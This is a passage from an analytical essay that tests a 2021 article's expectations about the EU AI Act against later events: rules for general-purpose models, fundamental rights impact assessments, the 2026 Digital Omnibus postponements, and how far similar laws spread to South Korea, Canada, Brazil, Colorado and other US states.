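The largest addition is the rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The Commission had built the draft around each system's intended purpose, but a model that can write a poem, summarise a contract or sort patients has no single purpose. The draft had no rules for such models, so Gaumond could not have explained any. Large language models already existed when she wrote, and a critic might have asked how the draft would treat them. But they became famous only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, almost 18 months after her article.

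ChatGPT did not start the legislative debate. Two months before its release, a compromise text from the Council of the European Union (2022) already had a separate title on general-purpose AI. The final chapter gives every provider of such a model four main duties:

- document how it trained and tested the model, and what the evaluations found
- give companies that build on the model the information they need to understand it and comply with the law
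- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content

Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses a "systemic risk". That term covers large-scale harm from the capabilities of the most advanced models. Under the Act, a model is presumed to have such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. The presidency recorded that the Council had wanted a threshold of 10²⁶ and Parliament one below 10²⁵.

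A common rule of thumb estimates the operations needed to train a model by multiplying its number of parameters (its adjustable numbers) by the number of word fragments in its training data, and then by six. A model with 400 billion parameters and 5 trillion fragments would need about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10¹²) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the threshold. Its provider would have to notify the Commission within two weeks, but could argue that the model was an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

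Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The Commission alone enforces these rules, through its AI Office, whereas the 2021 draft planned for national enforcement. The Commission can demand access to a model, order its withdrawal or impose fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

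The chapter also makes MacCarthy and Propp's remark that Big Tech had emerged "virtually unscathed" less accurate. Companies that develop the largest models now have duties however their customers use them, although the algorithms behind search and social media feeds are still not on the high-risk list. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, saw a significant shift from reactive to proactive governance. They thought this might ease the worry that regulators always lag behind technology, but questioned how enforceable, democratically legitimate and future-proof the rules would be.

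### Gaumond's second article and the impact assessment

Gaumond returned to the proposal while Parliament was still working on its position. In *Assessing Impacts of AI on Human Rights*, published by Lawfare on 27 January 2023, she and Catherine Régis, a law professor at the University of Montreal, argued that regulators concentrated on privacy and discrimination and neglected other rights. Software that screens job applicants' social media, for instance, might discourage people from speaking freely or attending a protest. Automated content moderation could also restrict expression. When YouTube replaced many human moderators with algorithms during the pandemic, the rate of wrongful removals doubled.

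Here Gaumond discussed who would write the technical standards, a question her 2021 article had not addressed. In December 2022 the Commission had drafted a request to CEN and CENELEC for ten standards, none of them specifically about human rights. Gaumond and Régis pointed out that these bodies specialise in product safety. Under the request, they had only to "gather relevant expertise" on fundamental rights, but they had to ensure the "effective participation" of smaller businesses.

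As a remedy, they proposed a mandatory human rights impact assessment, which they compared to an environmental impact statement. It would examine a system's technical workings, begin at the design stage and continue after launch. They criticised an assessment Facebook commissioned in 2018 on its role in Myanmar because the consultants ignored the news feed algorithm. They offered a Dutch framework covering more than a hundred rights and sub-rights as a better model. The Dutch parliament had voted in April 2022 to make such assessments mandatory for public institutions, after a discriminatory algorithm led to false accusations of child benefit fraud.

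Gaumond and Régis endorsed two changes to the proposal. The first, which Brandie Nonnecke and Philip Dawson had suggested, would make human rights an explicit part of the provider's risk management under Article 9. The 2024 Act adopted this change by requiring providers to identify foreseeable risks to "health, safety or fundamental rights". The second came from Parliament's two lead negotiators, who wanted every deployer of a high-risk system to assess its effects on fundamental rights. They had circulated that amendment on 9 January, before the article appeared.

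The second change survived in a much reduced form, which the presidency called a "light version" and "relatively easy to comply with". Under Article 27, two groups must make an assessment before they first use a system:

- public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, for any listed high-risk use except critical infrastructure
- any deployer that uses AI to judge creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance

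A public hospital must therefore assess its triage tool. It must describe how it will use the tool and how often, which patients the tool may affect and how it may harm them, who will oversee the tool, and what the hospital will do if something goes wrong. The hospital must send the results to the national authority on a template from the AI Office. It may reuse an earlier assessment, including one by the tool's provider.

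Article 27 exempts most private companies from the assessment, including an employer that ranks job applicants. It also exempts deployers whose systems are high-risk only because they form part of a regulated product, such as a machine. The Act therefore requires no assessment in either of Gaumond and Régis's main examples, since private employers are exempt and content moderation is not on the high-risk list. Article 27 also doesn't require a hospital to consult patients, whereas the Dutch framework includes guidelines for involving the people affected. Enforcement may be weak too. Article 99 sets maximum fines for breaches of many provisions but omits Article 27, so any penalty for skipping the assessment depends on national law.

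Lawmakers dealt with the worry about standards bodies more directly. If harmonised standards pay too little attention to fundamental rights, and no adequate ones are on the way, the Commission can write its own specifications. This power does not give human rights experts a role in writing the standards themselves.

### Doubts about the finished law

Nathalie Smuha and Karen Yeung examined the adopted text in *The European Union's AI Act* (2025). They saw the Act as recognition that the market alone cannot protect the EU's fundamental values from unregulated AI. But they criticized its concepts and regulatory machinery, which they thought gave "good reasons for skepticism" that its noble aims would become effective protection.

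Several provisions support their doubts. A provider decides whether its own system is exempt from the high-risk category, and if the system is not exempt, the provider usually also decides whether it complies. Deployers write their own impact assessments. Authorities can check this work later, but the public cannot see the database entries for high-risk systems used in policing, migration and border control, where mistakes can deprive people of their liberty.

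*The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking* argues that the EU undermines the protection of human rights by moving from the rights-based approach of its data protection law to a risk-based one in the Act. This objection is weaker because the Act applies alongside data protection law instead of replacing it. The rights to complain and to receive an explanation also make the 2024 Act less purely risk-based than the draft, though they do little for someone harmed by a system outside the high-risk list.

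Smuha (2025), in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, observed that regulators elsewhere had mostly issued ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations, while the EU chose binding rules. In a policy paper for the Jacques Delors Institute, written after Parliament's vote of June 2023, Barichella called the legislation imperfect but "a genuine attempt by public authorities" to respond to the technology. Checks before sale have an advantage over lawsuits because they can catch a fault before it hurts anyone and do not depend on a victim realising that software was involved.

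That advantage depends on someone doing the checks properly, so self-assessment remains the most serious weakness. Lawmakers kept the Commission's power to extend outside assessment to the other seven listed areas. Before using that power, the Commission must consider how well self-assessment has worked and whether the outside assessors, called notified bodies, have the capacity to do more.

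## Her expectations about timing and influence abroad, tested to 2026

Gaumond expected the EU institutions to need "at least two to three years" to agree on a final text, and then two more years before the law applied. From the date of her article, that meant the law would start to apply between June 2025 and June 2026, or later if the talks took longer. Negotiators reached their political agreement in December 2023, two and a half years after she wrote. The 2024 Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, with a general application date of 2 August 2026, slightly later than she forecast.

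Her expectation about timing was much less accurate for the high-risk rules, which bind the systems that concerned her most. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and dated 8 July 2026, postponed these rules. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the rules for listed uses would have applied. The dates below come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

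| Rules | Date in the 2024 Act | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Original eight bans | 2 February 2025 | unchanged |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
| Most other provisions | 2 August 2026 | unchanged |
| Bans added by the Omnibus | none | 2 December 2026 |
| Listed high-risk uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

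The rules will therefore apply to the listed uses six and a half years after Gaumond's article, and to regulated products more than seven years after it.

### Why the high-risk rules slipped

The main cause was a lack of harmonised standards. Without them, providers have to work out for themselves what counts as, for example, adequate accuracy. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver the high-risk standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025. According to the European Parliament, the first standard, on quality management for AI providers, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. The European Union also blamed late guidance and delays in setting up national authorities.

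Gaumond knew that the standards were "to be published later on", but her timetable made no allowance for a delay.

The postponement will still matter after 2027. A provider that has sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the rules apply can keep selling the same type and model afterwards without meeting them, as long as the design stays the same. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 could therefore be exempt for years, though software that changes often would lose the exemption with its first significant redesign.

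The Omnibus tightened the law in one respect. Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The provider of an ordinary image generator can also break the rule if such results are foreseeable and reproducible and it lacks adequate safeguards against them. Deployers break it only by using a system for that purpose. This practice was already widespread when lawmakers banned it, unlike the use of inaudible sound in a truck driver's cabin.

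Another change, in the Omnibus, made one of Gaumond's errors true for machinery. She had described the AI requirements for regulated products in general as built into the sectoral laws. The Commission must now write equivalent requirements into the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), a critic of what she considers overregulation, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and said that Brussels had merely bought itself time. That fairly describes what happened to the listed uses, whose main requirements were kept but postponed, though it is less fair to the new bans and the change for machinery.

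### Three claims about influence

Gaumond's case for American involvement rested on the Brussels effect, which she defined as the EU's attempt to apply its own rules to foreigners through laws that reach beyond its borders. But the evidence she took from Anu Bradford, the legal scholar who coined the term, concerned companies and countries adopting EU-style rules themselves. Google, Netflix, Airbnb and Uber had each adopted a single worldwide privacy policy that complied with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, and nearly 120 countries had passed privacy laws inspired by the EU's.

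Her argument contains three claims: that the law binds foreign firms, that firms will follow it even where it doesn't bind them, and that other governments will copy it. Any of these could be true without the others.

Gaumond's first expectation has held up. Article 2 of the 2024 Act kept the draft's rule that providers and deployers outside the EU are covered if their system's output is used in the EU. Once the high-risk rules apply, they will cover a Toronto firm that uses AI to rank job applicants for an employer in Lyon and emails back the results, even if the firm has never sold software in Europe. MacCarthy and Propp called this an "effects" test and noted that it could reach companies with no presence in the EU market.

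Gaumond saw the rule as a sign of the Commission's "hegemonic aims". South Korea's AI law makes that reading doubtful, because it also covers foreign companies whose systems may affect users in the country. Such companies must appoint a local representative if they exceed certain thresholds, such as a million daily Korean users. A more ordinary explanation for such rules is that a law binding only domestic companies would put them at a disadvantage.

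### What companies do outside Europe

There is little evidence for the second claim, mainly because the high-risk rules do not apply yet. A company that sells recruitment software in Paris and Chicago, for example, has had little reason to change the Chicago version.

The rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025, allow a partial test of the EU's influence abroad. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice for complying with them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Developers usually train a large model once and then offer it in many countries, so a safety test done for European purposes may also benefit users elsewhere. But several of the signatories had published safety frameworks before the code existed, so it is hard to tell how much the EU changed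 their behaviour.

Companies can also treat Europe separately. In 2024 Meta kept its multimodal models, which process images as well as text, out of the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation. Its complaint was mainly about data protection law, which is also where Gaumond found her examples of worldwide compliance.

### What other governments copied

Gaumond thought similar approaches in several countries might make risk-based regulation the international norm. Besides the EU draft, she cited a Canadian directive on automated decisions in government and the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019, an American bill that Congress never passed. Both predated the draft, so a country with a risk-based law has not necessarily copied the EU.

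Four later attempts show how far the resemblance goes.

| Measure | Status in late 2026 | In common with the EU | Main differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | in force, most fines deferred | duties for sensitive uses and for the most powerful models | no list of bans, no CE-style marking, low fines |
| Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act | lapsed | duties for "high-impact" systems, fines tied to turnover | private sector only, uses left to later regulations |
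| Brazil's Bill 2338/2023 | before the lower house | risk levels, banned uses, human oversight | payment for copyright holders |
| Colorado's AI Act of 2024 | repealed before it took effect | "high-risk" systems, impact assessments | no list of bans, no conformity assessment |

South Korea offers the best evidence of copying. Its parliament passed its AI law in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Choi wrote in *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* that the law drew on international discussions, including the EU's Act, and defines AI systems in similar terms. Andrew Eichen, writing for a privacy professionals' association, reported that companies can reuse an EU fundamental rights impact assessment in Korea, but warned them not to assume that their existing compliance programmes would be enough.

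Korea and the EU classify sensitive uses of AI differently. In Korea, a company first asks whether its system operates in a designated field, such as healthcare, energy or employment, and then whether it could significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights. The system generally doesn't count as high-impact if someone with proper authority actually reviews the output and makes the final decision. Software that scores job applicants could therefore avoid Korea's high-impact duties if a manager properly reviews each score. The EU would still treat the software as high-risk because it profiles people.

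Penalties differ even more. The maximum Korean fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, while the 2024 Act allows fines of tens of millions of euros. Choi counted only three kinds of violation that could lead to a fine in Korea. The Korean government describes its approach as "minimum regulation", according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. It has put off most investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious harm such as loss of life. Seoul Shinmun's *“AI 늦출 여유 없다”…정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화* (2026) reported that the government is also rewriting its guidance on which systems count as high-impact and hopes to finish in January 2027.

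Canada, where Gaumond was studying, proposed an AI law but did not pass it. The government introduced the bill in June 2022, and it died in January 2025 when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau suspended Parliament. Evan Solomon, who became the country's first AI minister that May, said he would put less emphasis on regulation and more on economic benefits.

Brazil's Senate unanimously approved its AI bill on 10 December 2024. The Chamber of Deputies planned to vote on 27 May 2026 but repeatedly postponed the vote, according to TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026), and the bill was still in the Chamber in November. If the Chamber changes it significantly, the Senate must vote again. The Senate's version would ban autonomous weapons, whereas the EU's Act does not cover military AI. It would also make AI developers pay copyright holders,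 according to Caldero's *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026). The EU requires only a copyright policy and a summary of the training content.

Brazilian regulators have meanwhile written rules for their own fields. Since August 2026, a Federal Council of Medicine resolution has reserved final decisions on diagnosis and treatment for doctors and barred AI systems from giving diagnoses directly to patients.

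Colorado came closest to bringing the EU's approach to the United States. Its 2024 law would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care, and called for annual impact assessments. Governor Jared Polis signed its repeal on 14 May 2026, weeks before the law was to take effect. Senate majority leader Robert Rodriguez, a sponsor of the replacement, called the original "pretty aggressive" in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

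Colorado's replacement law drops the high-risk category. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), it covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about consumers, imposes disclosure duties and gives consumers rights. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by x.AI delays it. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* puts the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation.

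Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists the EU's own delay among the signs of concern about overregulation that led to the repeal. European negotiators didn't agree on the delay until the month of the repeal, too late for their agreement to have started the process in Colorado, but the Commission had proposed it in November 2025. If the delay did contribute to the repeal, the EU influenced American law in the opposite direction from the one Gaumond expected.

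### Doubts about the Brussels effect

In Renaissance Numérique's *Regulating AI in a fragmented world* (2026), Florence G'sell, a law professor on secondment at Stanford, predicts that the Brussels effect "is not going to materialize" for the AI Act as it did for the GDPR. She blames American pressure and European retreat, and thinks postponing the high-risk rules sends a contradictory signal. She describes South Korea's law as "very basic".

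Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung tentatively reached the opposite conclusion in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They expected parts of the EU's rules to spread through both companies and other governments, and thought that large American technology companies with high-risk systems were especially likely to change their products worldwide. Nobody can test the prediction about companies yet because of the delay. Korea's law partly supports the prediction about governments, since it adopts the EU's categories, but its penalties are far weaker.

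The comparison with data protection is also weaker evidence against the AI Act's influence abroad than it seems. Bradford published her figure of nearly 120 countries in 2020, only two years after the GDPR took effect, so many of those countries must have followed the EU's 1995 directive. The AI Act has been in force for little more than two years, compared with the 25 years that EU privacy law had to spread. G'sell's doubts are still reasonable, because countries are less likely to copy rules that the EU keeps postponing.

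Others expect the Act to spread and are worried about it. Daniel Leufer, whom Gaumond had cited on facial recognition bans in American cities, wrote *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking* with Fanny Hidvegi and Alessia Zornetta. They fear that governments will copy the risk-based approach when a rights-based law would protect people better. One reply is that in many places, as in Canada, the realistic alternative to a risk-based law is no general AI law at all. But Colorado partly supports their argument, because legislators there dropped the risk category and still gave consumers rights.

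G'sell herself defends the Act on grounds other than its influence abroad. In her view, the EU aimed to prevent 27 different national laws, not to regulate the whole world. By that standard, whether companies face one set of rules within Europe matters much more than how many other countries copy the Act.

### The United States and the invitation

MacCarthy and Propp predicted that the United States would not copy the EU's general risk-based rules, its assessments before sale or its monitoring after sale. Gaumond repeated the predictions about assessments and monitoring. Congress has passed no general law of this kind, and even Colorado's original Act did not require a conformity assessment, so the prediction about assessments before sale has held.

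Monitoring after sale is less clear-cut. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for developers of the most powerful models. California's, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York will require reports within 72 hours from 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will add annual independent audits in 2028. Incident reporting is a form of monitoring, but these laws depend on who develops a model and how powerful it is, and do not list sensitive uses such as hiring or credit. They are closer to the EU's chapter on general-purpose models, though that does not prove the states borrowed from it.

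Gaumond ended her article by urging the United States to accept the EU's December 2020 offer to "start acting together on AI". The two sides did work together for a time, launching a Trade and Technology Council 11 days after her article appeared. Through the council, they produced a joint roadmap on trustworthy AI in 2022 and a shared list of definitions in 2023. They never agreed to recognise each other's conformity assessments, a possibility MacCarthy and Propp had raised.

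In October 2022 American officials also tried to influence the law itself, sending European governments a paper that asked for a narrower definition of AI, among other things. The final definition was narrower, but many European companies and several member states had wanted that too, so little of the change can be credited to the United States.

Cooperation faded after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. At the AI summit in Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance warned European governments against excessive regulation, and the United States declined to sign the closing declaration.
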